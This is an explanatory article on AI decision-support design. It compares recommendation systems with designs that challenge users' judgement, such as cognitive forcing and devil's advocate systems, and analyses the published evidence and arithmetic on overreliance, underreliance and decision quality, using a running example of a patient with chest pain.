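# Decision support that assists and decision support that challenges: effects on errors and overreliance

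## Systems that assist and systems that challenge

Decision support is software that informs a decision a person formally makes. Physicians use it to diagnose, judges to set bail, and banks to decide on loans. Most systems recommend an answer, usually with an explanation, and the person accepts or rejects it. A smaller group tests or opposes the person's own judgement instead. Some make the person answer before the system does, some lay out the evidence against a favoured option, and some present arguments or objections. Their designers want to reduce a well-documented problem: people often accept wrong recommendations. The other effects of these designs are an open question, since an objection can also lead someone away from a good decision, and answering it takes time.

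### One patient and five designs

Suppose an emergency physician sees a 61-year-old man with sudden chest pain, shortness of breath and a racing heart, two days after a long flight. Her provisional diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, which is usually treated with a drug that stops blood from clotting. But the pain also runs through to his back, and a nurse has recorded a much lower blood pressure in his left arm than in his right. Those findings suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and in that case the drug could kill him. The hospital's diagnostic system is usually right but may be wrong about this man.

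An assistive system shows the physician its recommendation, such as "pulmonary embolism" or "aortic dissection", perhaps with a probability and the findings that most influenced it. She then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

A challenge design is support that its makers built to test or oppose her judgement. Four versions could run on the same underlying software:

- Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes her think before she takes the advice. She has to enter a diagnosis, or wait, before the system's answer appears.
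- Evaluative support gives evidence for and against each option and no recommendation. The difference between the arms appears under "against embolism" and again under "for dissection", and she draws the conclusion.
- A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it is wrong. She enters "embolism" and gets the best available case against embolism. Had she entered "dissection", she would have got the case against that.
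- A critiquing system examines her answer or her reasons and objects only when it finds a fault. If it finds one, the screen might point out that a clot in the lungs does not explain the two blood pressures. Otherwise she sees nothing.

Debate belongs to the family as well: two systems argue for opposing diagnoses and the physician judges between them.

People describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop", which hides their differences. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define the human-in-the-loop as a decision-maker who "retains discretionary power to override initially generated AI recommendations". This definition fits the assistive design well but the others poorly, because it assumes that the system has already given an answer. The broader meaning, a person who formally makes the decision whatever the order of events,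 covers every design here but doesn't distinguish between them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize this vagueness. They would rather know whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution, and whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it. For example, "human in the loop" describes both a hospital system that orders the anticlotting drug unless the physician cancels and one that waits for her signature.

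### What the word "adversarial" runs together

"Adversarial" is a poor label for challenge designs, though part of the literature uses it. In machine learning, the word usually refers to inputs that an attacker crafts to fool a model. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) uses "adversarial debate" for an exchange between two programs, in which a "Devil Agent" rebuts an "Angel Agent" over each candidate diagnosis. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the adversarial element is the clinician's reasoning, which the researchers deliberately corrupted before giving it to an AI system. Even among systems that challenge a human decision-maker, the label covers at least five separate choices.

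One difference between designs is whether the person answers before seeing the system's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish a concurrent arrangement, where the person sees the task and the advice together, from a sequential one, where the person decides, sees the advice and decides again. The sequential order lets researchers see what the advice changed. But people may anchor on their first guess, and many workplaces have no step for recording an unaided judgement.

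Designs also differ in what they challenge. A system can challenge the physician's answer ("embolism"), her reasons ("recent flight, fast heart"), the recommendation the system itself has just made, or the majority view of a group of specialists. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) compared nine designs meant to provoke reflection and found that five never ask for the person's own rationale. Without that rationale, a devil's advocate system that is given only the answer "embolism" cannot distinguish a physician who missed the arm readings from one who saw them and attributed them to an old narrowing of an artery.

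An objection is sincere if the system's analysis favours another answer or has found a fault, and assigned if the system objects regardless of its analysis. The two kinds carry different amounts of information. Designers also choose whether to show the system's own answer. In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, cognitive forcing reveals that answer late or in part, while evaluative support and the devil's advocate withhold it. Even when the answer is withheld, a sincere objection to one of only two options reveals it.

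Last, systems differ in whether the person has to respond. The physician might be able to close the objection with a click, or the software might hold her drug order until she types a reason. Two products sold as a "devil's advocate" could differ on most of these points, in which case a trial of one would be weak evidence about the other.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance means failing to follow it when it is right. The simplest way to measure them uses two fractions:

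Overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

Underreliance rate = right recommendations not followed ÷ all right recommendations

These are easy to collect and somewhat misleading. If the physician had settled on embolism before she read the system's mistaken "embolism", she counts as overreliant although the system changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer twice, before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

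Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person started wrong, got right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases where the person started wrong and got right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person started right, got wrong advice and kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person started right and got wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Underreliance is 1 minus RAIR, and overreliance is 1 minus RSR. In the experiment that introduced them, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict and could then revise their answers. When the verdict came without an explanation, participants switched to correct advice only 29.6% of the time and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so underreliance was more common than overreliance. However, the researchers had chosen reviews so that the classifier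 was wrong on half of them, which made it reasonable to ignore much of its advice.

An experiment has to report both fractions, because an intervention can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in a challenge design, where a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

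Studies also measure overreliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple fractions, ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the system's influence helped or harmed. Two papers that both report "overreliance" may therefore be measuring different things. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, so their results may not apply in hospitals.

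Reliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude like trust. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

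Decision quality, a separate measure, is how often final decisions are right, with errors weighted by harm where the harms differ. For the man with chest pain they differ a great deal, since a needless scan of the aorta does far less harm than giving an anticlotting drug to someone whose aorta is torn. Schoeffer and colleagues use a small example to show that decision quality can vary widely even when a person follows a system equally often. A system makes ten recommendations on yes-or-no questions, seven of them right, and a person follows seven of the ten. If she follows the seven right ones and rejects the rest, all ten decisions are right. If her three rejections all fall on right recommendations, her accuracy is 40%. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong, her expected accuracy is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

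Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this observation into a measure. They define the level of reliance as a probability,

γ = Pr(final answer = system's answer | system's answer ≠ person's answer),

and then compare real participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks the better of the two answers as well as anyone could. Call the ideal score R and the participants' actual score B. Between them lies Rᵐ, the best score available to somebody who sides with the system exactly as often as the participants did. The gap R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the system too often or too seldom. The gap Rᵐ − B is what they call discrimination loss: however often the participants sided with the system, it is what they lost by doing so on the wrong patients. Scores are in payoffs, so the framework can count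 a missed dissection for more than a wasted scan.

For challenge designs, this split is more informative than a count of overreliance. Merely making physicians suspicious will lower γ, but to shrink the discrimination loss, an interface must help them see which recommendations deserve suspicion.

### When person and system share an error

Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the person's provisional answer is right and whether the system's answer is right. The system's answer is the one its model ranks first, even if the screen never shows it. The table shows what each design can do in each cell. These possibilities follow from how the designs work and are not measured effects.

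| Design | Person right, system right | Person right, system wrong | Person wrong, system right | Both hold the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Confirms the right answer | Can draw the person into an error | Can correct the error | Confirms the error |
| Cognitive forcing (answer first) | Confirms, after extra effort | Person has an answer of her own to set against the advice | Can correct, unless she clings to her first answer | Confirms the error, unless the extra thought exposed it |
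| Evaluative support | Supports the answer but also displays doubts | Can mislead, though there is no verdict to copy | Can correct, if she draws the conclusion | May still display the contrary evidence |
| Devil's advocate | False alarm | False alarm | Can prompt a correction | Still objects |
| Critiquing system | Silent | False alarm | Can prompt a correction | Silent |

A false alarm is an objection to a correct decision. Debate does not fit the rows neatly, because the systems argue both sides in every cell. It can correct a shared error only if one of the systems argues for the right answer.

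The last column is the hard case because the physician thinks the man has an embolism and the model also ranks embolism first. A recommendation makes matters worse here, since she reads the agreement as a second opinion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning. A critiquing system that checks her diagnosis against its own finds nothing to report, and she may take the lack of criticism as approval. A system that examines her reasons might still flag that they leave out the arm readings. Evaluative support at least shows her those readings, provided that the software registers them. The devil's advocate is the only design in the table certain to produce a challenge here, because it is assigned to object, but the challenge may not be useful, since it may argue for pneumonia.

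How much this matters depends on how often the physician and the system are wrong about the same patients. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the physician is wrong about 15 and the system about 10. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about one or two patients. If the same misleading findings cause both to err, that number can reach 10. A devil's advocate that challenged all 100 of the physician's judgments would raise 85 false alarms.

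A system that reads the physician's notes before answering may increase errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used 92 clinician submissions on diagnostic cases. In 25 of them, the clinician's list of possible diagnoses lacked the right one and the proposed next steps omitted what was needed to reach it. This proportion is not an error rate for ordinary practice. But according to the paper's title, clinician input steers AI towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones, and a system steered this way offers no independent check on the clinician.

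The standard reliance measures leave out cases in which the person and the system give the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can then tell whom the person relied on. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for disagreements, and their ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the system's, so it cannot be right when both wrongly answer "embolism." If a devil's advocate led the physician to scan the aorta and correct the diagnosis, RAIR and RSR would not change, but the simple overreliance rate would fall and more patients would be correctly diagnosed.

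## Recommendations with explanations, and when relying on them less improves decisions

The argument for challenge designs has three premises: people follow wrong advice, a challenge makes them follow it less, and following it less improves their decisions. If all three hold, the hospital should replace a screen that recommends "pulmonary embolism" with one that makes the physician defend her diagnosis. The second premise is a separate claim for each design, because waiting for an answer is different from reading an argument against your own. The first and third are more general. Researchers have tested the first on ordinary recommendation systems for years, and much of the third follows from arithmetic.

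### Whether people follow wrong advice

People often rely too much on AI recommendations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls overreliance the most frequent error in experiments on people who decide with AI help. There are signs of it outside the laboratory too. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). The agreement rate doesn't show how often users accept wrong predictions, because it counts agreement with right and wrong predictions together. Much of the agreement may concern inmates whom the program rates as low risk, where it could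 well be right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Effects are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

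| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

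On average, people did better with AI help than alone, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was stronger. In one set of experiments in the sample, by Cabrera and colleagues, the pair did worse than the stronger of the two on one task and better on another. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

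The most negative result, −0.54, shows that the participants judging hotel reviews were bad at choosing when to override the system. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score the same as the system, so to score lower, these participants must have rejected right recommendations more often than wrong ones. They may also have relied on the system too much, following plenty of wrong advice, but this comparison cannot show that, and overriding more often would not by itself have closed the gap.

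The pattern seen with older predictive models also appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

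*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) looked more directly at whether people catch bad advice. Its 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted American high school students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test. For each student, they had nine facts and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The recommendation became the final prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first. Allowing adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

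Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, but they did not focus on the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova counted a recommendation as a large error if it missed by 26 percentiles or more (the worst quarter). Participants adjusted 60% of the large errors and 64% of the smaller ones. When they made adjustments, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the smaller ones by 11.3. They also felt more confident in their predictions than participants who couldn't adjust the recommendations.

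Part of this was probably unavoidable, because the participants saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. When a recommendation missed by 26 percentiles, the student had most likely done much better or worse than such a profile suggests, and nothing on the screen could have revealed that. The physician treating the man with chest pain is better placed, because she can examine him and may have information that the software lacks. The experiment is good evidence that being able to intervene does not make people catch the worst errors, but weaker evidence about experts who have their own information.

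Some results point the other way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate at which wrong advice misled them rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. When one of the two systems reinforced a team's error by endorsing its wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

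*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) presents ambiguous findings as evidence of overreliance. People saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Seeing the answers helped people little where the model was wrong, but there is no sign that it made them less accurate.

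People often accept wrong advice, so the first premise holds in that sense. But they also often reject right advice, which in some settings is the larger problem. A design that aims only to stop people from accepting wrong advice assumes that this error does more harm.

### What an explanation can add

Designers of assistive systems usually respond to the danger of wrong advice by adding explanations, hoping that people will notice when the reasoning is bad. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence significantly changed how well people and systems performed together. In their 2026 update, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that differed in many other ways.

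Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average effect in the 2024 meta-analysis obscures a difference related to feedback. They reviewed its 74 papers to see which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included a condition that did. When participants received explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations fell short of the better of human and AI by 0.31. With both, the estimate was +0.3, although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Perhaps people need to see a system fail a few times before they can tell a good explanation from one that is merely plausible. No paper in the set varied only the feedback, so the difference could have other causes.

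The best recent result for the assistive side comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT-5's answers on the screen. The researchers picked questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

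| What participants saw | Chose the right answer when the model was right | Chose the right answer when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model alone scored 60%, so only the group that saw its explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers. The explanations improved decisions both when the model was right and when it was wrong, which is rare. About two-thirds of the 24-point gain over showing the answers alone came from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. A challenge design aimed only at reducing overreliance would have missed most of the available improvement.

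The groups were small, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from the results. No group worked without help, so nobody knows how these students would have scored alone. The explanations were also unusual, because Cohen and colleagues had asked the model for one or two sentences on every answer option, including the ones it rejected. Participants therefore got both a verdict and something close to evaluative support, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

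The same researchers also tested people on visual puzzles, in which a person finds the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among 100 students, those without help scored 24.6%, and those with any form of AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the forms. Students who read the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's prediction, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

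### Why cheap checking matters

An explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat reliance as a choice between spending effort on the task and accepting what the system proposes. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it closely. The researchers think this accounts for many disappointing results. For instance, checking a written explanation of a reading comprehension answer takes about as much work as reading the passage.

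They tested the idea on mazes, where tracing a route is much easier than finding one. Across five studies with 731 participants and a simulated AI:

- On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. On hard ones they reduced it.
- Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more.
- Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.
- People put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

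Following advice without checking it can be a reasonable choice for the person who does it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) makes this point with a formal model in which people accept advice because overriding it is not worth the effort, even though they know how accurate the system is. A simplified version is

accept the advice if (p − s) × V < c,

where p is the person's chance of being right alone, s is the system's, V is what a right answer is worth to her and c is the cost of working it out. Take a loan officer who would be right 85% of the time alone, with a system that is right 80% of the time. If a right decision is worth an hour of her time to her, doing the work herself gains her three minutes on average. If the work takes four minutes, she accepts the advice. The applicant might well prefer that she didn't.

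Designers can therefore make checking easier, as a good explanation does, or make unthinking agreement harder, as many challenge designs do. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe cognitive forcing as changing the effort involved. Making checking easier is preferable where possible, since it demands less of users.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. The law questions suited explanations because everything needed to check an argument was on the page. With the visual puzzles, readers had to turn sentences back into shapes, which may be one reason the explanations failed there.

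Medicine has both kinds. An explanation is easiest to check when it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. Suppose the hospital's system wrongly recommends "embolism" for the man with chest pain and explains that he has just taken a long flight, is short of breath and has a racing heart. All of that is true, so the physician can confirm it without learning that the recommendation is wrong. If the explanation had also said that his blood pressure was equal in both arms, the physician could have found the mistake by glancing at the nurse's note.

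### When following advice less raises accuracy

When a challenge works as intended, people follow wrong advice less often. They usually follow correct advice less often too, because they cannot tell the two apart perfectly. Whether decisions improve depends on the size of each change and on how often the system is right.

Take a task with two options and a system that is right with probability a. Let o be the overreliance rate and u the underreliance rate, both as simple fractions. With two options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation is automatically right. Her accuracy is therefore

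accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o).

If a challenge lowers o by an amount F and raises u by an amount R, accuracy changes by (1 − a)F − aR. So the challenge raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × F > a × R,

or, dividing through,

F ÷ R > a ÷ (1 − a).

A more accurate system gives people fewer wrong recommendations to catch and more right ones to mistakenly reject. If the system is right 90% of the time, relying on it less improves decisions only when overreliance falls by more than nine percentage points for each point that underreliance rises. If it is right 65% of the time, overreliance has to fall by only about 1.9 points. One experiment on challenging people's answers compared these two levels of accuracy.

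In a hypothetical example, a challenge cuts overreliance from 60% to 30% and raises underreliance from 5% to 10%. Most people would call that a success, since overreliance falls by six times as many percentage points as underreliance rises.

| | System right 90% of the time | System right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio needed to break even | 9 to 1 | about 1.9 to 1 |
| Accuracy without the challenge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
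| Accuracy with the challenge | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 90.0% | 65.0% |

The same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in one hospital and raises it by more than seven in another. A 6-to-1 challenge breaks even when the system is about 86% accurate. With the better system, the physician would do best to accept every recommendation, whether or not she is challenged. Following a wrong one wouldn't make her foolish, because a sound strategy sometimes has a bad outcome. Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it.

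Laboratory experiments tend to make challenge designs look better than they would in practice, because researchers need many system errors to study. Cohen and colleagues chose items on which the model was right 60% of the time, and Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment used a classifier that was right on half. The break-even ratios at those accuracy levels are 1.5 to 1 and 1 to 1. A challenge could easily do better than break even in these experiments and still do harm with a system that is right 90% of the time.

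### Earlier versions of the argument

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) had already made a closely related argument in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, about expert systems and other computer systems that give fallible advice. They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time unaided. To be careful, she accepts its advice half the time, but she can't tell good advice from bad. When she rejects it, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Together, she and the aid are right 55% of the time, worse than either alone. If she instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, they reach 66%, still below the aid's own score. Lehner and colleagues concluded that considering advice without being able to judge it is worse than routinely accepting it or routinely ignoring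 it.

Their example also involves more than the two options the formula assumes, because a diagnosis has many possible answers. A physician who rejects a wrong one may settle on another wrong one. If she finds the right answer only a fraction r of the time after rejecting a wrong recommendation, the benefit of the challenge is multiplied by r, and the break-even ratio becomes a ÷ ((1 − a) × r). With r at one half, the ratio doubles to 18 to 1 for the 90% system and to about 3.7 to 1 for the 65% system. A good challenge would therefore also help her find the right answer.

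Schoeffer and colleagues proved that a person is more accurate than the system only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. The break-even condition applies the same comparison to the effect of a challenge, which has to add more correct overrides than wrong ones. They also showed that a person who overrides too often will do worse than the system, however well she chooses which recommendations to override. If the system is right 90% of the time, this happens to anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations, even if every recommendation she follows is right. Luck also makes experiments harder to interpret. If the system is right 60% of the time, a person who overrides five of 100 recommendations, chosen at random, still has about a 31% chance of being more accurate than the system.

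When Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to published data, one result contradicted the third premise. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, people given one kind of explanation followed 85.9% of the recommendations from a system that was right about 67% of the time. By that measure, they relied on it far too much. Yet they overrode right recommendations in 10.0% of all decisions and wrong ones in 4.1%. If a challenge had led them to override more often in the same proportion, accuracy would have fallen further.

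*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the system was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Overriding at random at the same rate would have given about 22.9% and 7.6%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

Its interface conditions also test the break-even condition. As the interfaces grew richer from the first condition to the fourth, participants followed more of both the correct and incorrect advice. Overreliance rose from 56.4% to 64.4%, and underreliance fell from 32.3% to 22.7%. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.9%, so measuring overreliance alone would have made the richer interface look harmful. Going from the fourth condition back to the first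 lowers overreliance by 8 points but raises underreliance by 9.6. With a system that is right 75% of the time, overreliance must fall by at least three points for each point that underreliance rises, or accuracy drops.

One solution is to challenge people selectively. The a in the formula can be the system's accuracy on a subset of patients. If the software can identify cases in which it is more likely to be wrong, a challenge limited to those cases has a lower threshold to meet. Cohen and colleagues tested a related rule on students' existing answers to the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the model's answer when the model's highest probability exceeded the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students' own answers. However, this was a calculation with no new participants, and the rule will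 not help when a system is confidently wrong.

### When one error is worse than another

Accuracy treats every mistake as equal. To allow for harm, multiply each side of the condition by the cost of the error it concerns. A challenge then reduces total harm only if

F ÷ R > (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (harm of rejecting right advice ÷ harm of following wrong advice).

In the invented example with the 90% system, the challenge reduces the wrong recommendations followed from 60 to 30 in every 1,000 decisions, but increases the right ones rejected from 45 to 90, so total errors rise from 105 to 120. The challenge is still worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

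Schoeffer and colleagues use F-beta scores to account for some errors being worse than others. These scores combine the share of followed recommendations that were correct with the share of correct recommendations that the person followed, and whoever uses the score chooses how to weight the two. One version, F0.5, penalizes following wrong advice more than rejecting correct advice. That suits some tasks, but in medicine the harm usually depends on which disease the physician misses, and she can miss it by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

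For the man with chest pain, we assume that giving the anticlotting drug to someone with a torn aorta does 20 times as much harm as a needless scan. We also assume, for now, that the system is right 90% of the time whichever of the two diagnoses it recommends. When it recommends "embolism", following it wrongly leads to the dangerous error, while rejecting it wrongly leads only to a needless scan. The break-even ratio is then 0.45 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so each point of rise in correct advice rejected is offset by a fall of less than half a point in wrong advice followed. When the system recommends "dissection", the harms are reversed and the ratio rises to 180 to 1.

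| Per 1,000 recommendations | Dangerous errors | Needless scans | Total harm, in scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Embolism", no challenge | 60 | 45 | 1,245 |
| "Embolism", with challenge | 30 | 90 | 690 |
| "Dissection", no challenge | 45 | 60 | 960 |
| "Dissection", with challenge | 90 | 30 | 1,830 |

Accuracy falls from 89.5% to 88.0% in both halves of the table, but total harm falls by almost half in one and nearly doubles in the other. A hospital with these numbers should challenge physicians who are about to accept "embolism" but not those about to accept "dissection".

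This result depends on the assumption of equal accuracy. Dissection is rare, so many of a real system's warnings about it would be false. If only one warning in five were right, the break-even ratio for "dissection" would be 5 to 1, and the same 6-to-1 challenge would slightly reduce harm there too. The designer therefore needs to know how often each kind of recommendation is right, not just the accuracy of the system as a whole.

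## Making people judge before they see the system's answer

Cognitive forcing, the mildest of the challenge designs, only withholds the system's recommendation until the physician has entered her own diagnosis, waited, or asked to see it. The system doesn't argue against her diagnosis of embolism or look for faults in it, so any improvement has to come from what she already knows or can find on the chart.

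Medicine used cognitive forcing before the field of AI did. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that the physician must explicitly exclude an alternative.

### What an interruption could change

One reason to expect judging first to help is anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. A physician who sees "pulmonary embolism" before she opens the chart may read it with that diagnosis in mind and notice the long flight more than the two blood pressures.

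People can also overrely on a system out of habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom weigh each recommendation on its merits because doing so takes effort. Instead, people act on a general opinion of how good the system is, and they may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Someone in this habit won't notice that today's explanation leaves out the arm readings. A pause or an empty answer box might interrupt the habit long enough for them to notice.

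Answering first also gives the physician a diagnosis to compare with the system's. If she has written "dissection" and the system suggests "embolism", she knows that at least one of the two is wrong. She may never notice such a conflict if she hasn't written down her own answer first.

People who commit to an answer first may resist good advice as much as bad, because they anchor on their own answer instead of the system's. Overreliance then falls, but underreliance rises.

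### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

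The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate. Its explanation listed four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. Three designs forced participants to think first:

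- On demand: the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the system's confidence whenever it was low. Participants in a sixth condition had no AI. The table pools the three forcing designs into one group and the two immediate designs into another, as the researchers' main analysis did.

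| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong suggestions cut the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%. Forcing reversed a little under half of that drop, but people still did much worse on those questions than others who had never seen a suggestion.

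Over all the questions, forcing made no significant difference, apparently because a loss on the questions the AI got right offset the gain on those it got wrong. The averages imply that on questions the AI got right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. A loss of about five points on three-quarters of the questions nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on the rest, as the break-even condition predicts for a system that is right 75% of the time. The size of the loss is an estimate from rounded figures, but the totals could not have come out level without some loss. Participants in every condition scored below the AI alone.

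The experiment cannot show which kind of interruption works. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It would be useful to know whether the 30-second wait is enough, because waiting is a very different thing to ask of a busy physician than giving an unaided first answer.

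The ratings don't clearly show that people dislike the designs that help them, although the abstract presents the result that way and the experiment is often remembered for it. On five-point scales, trust was 3.91 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult. There is better evidence for a trade-off in the finding that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the questions it got wrong, though this correlation may reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs.

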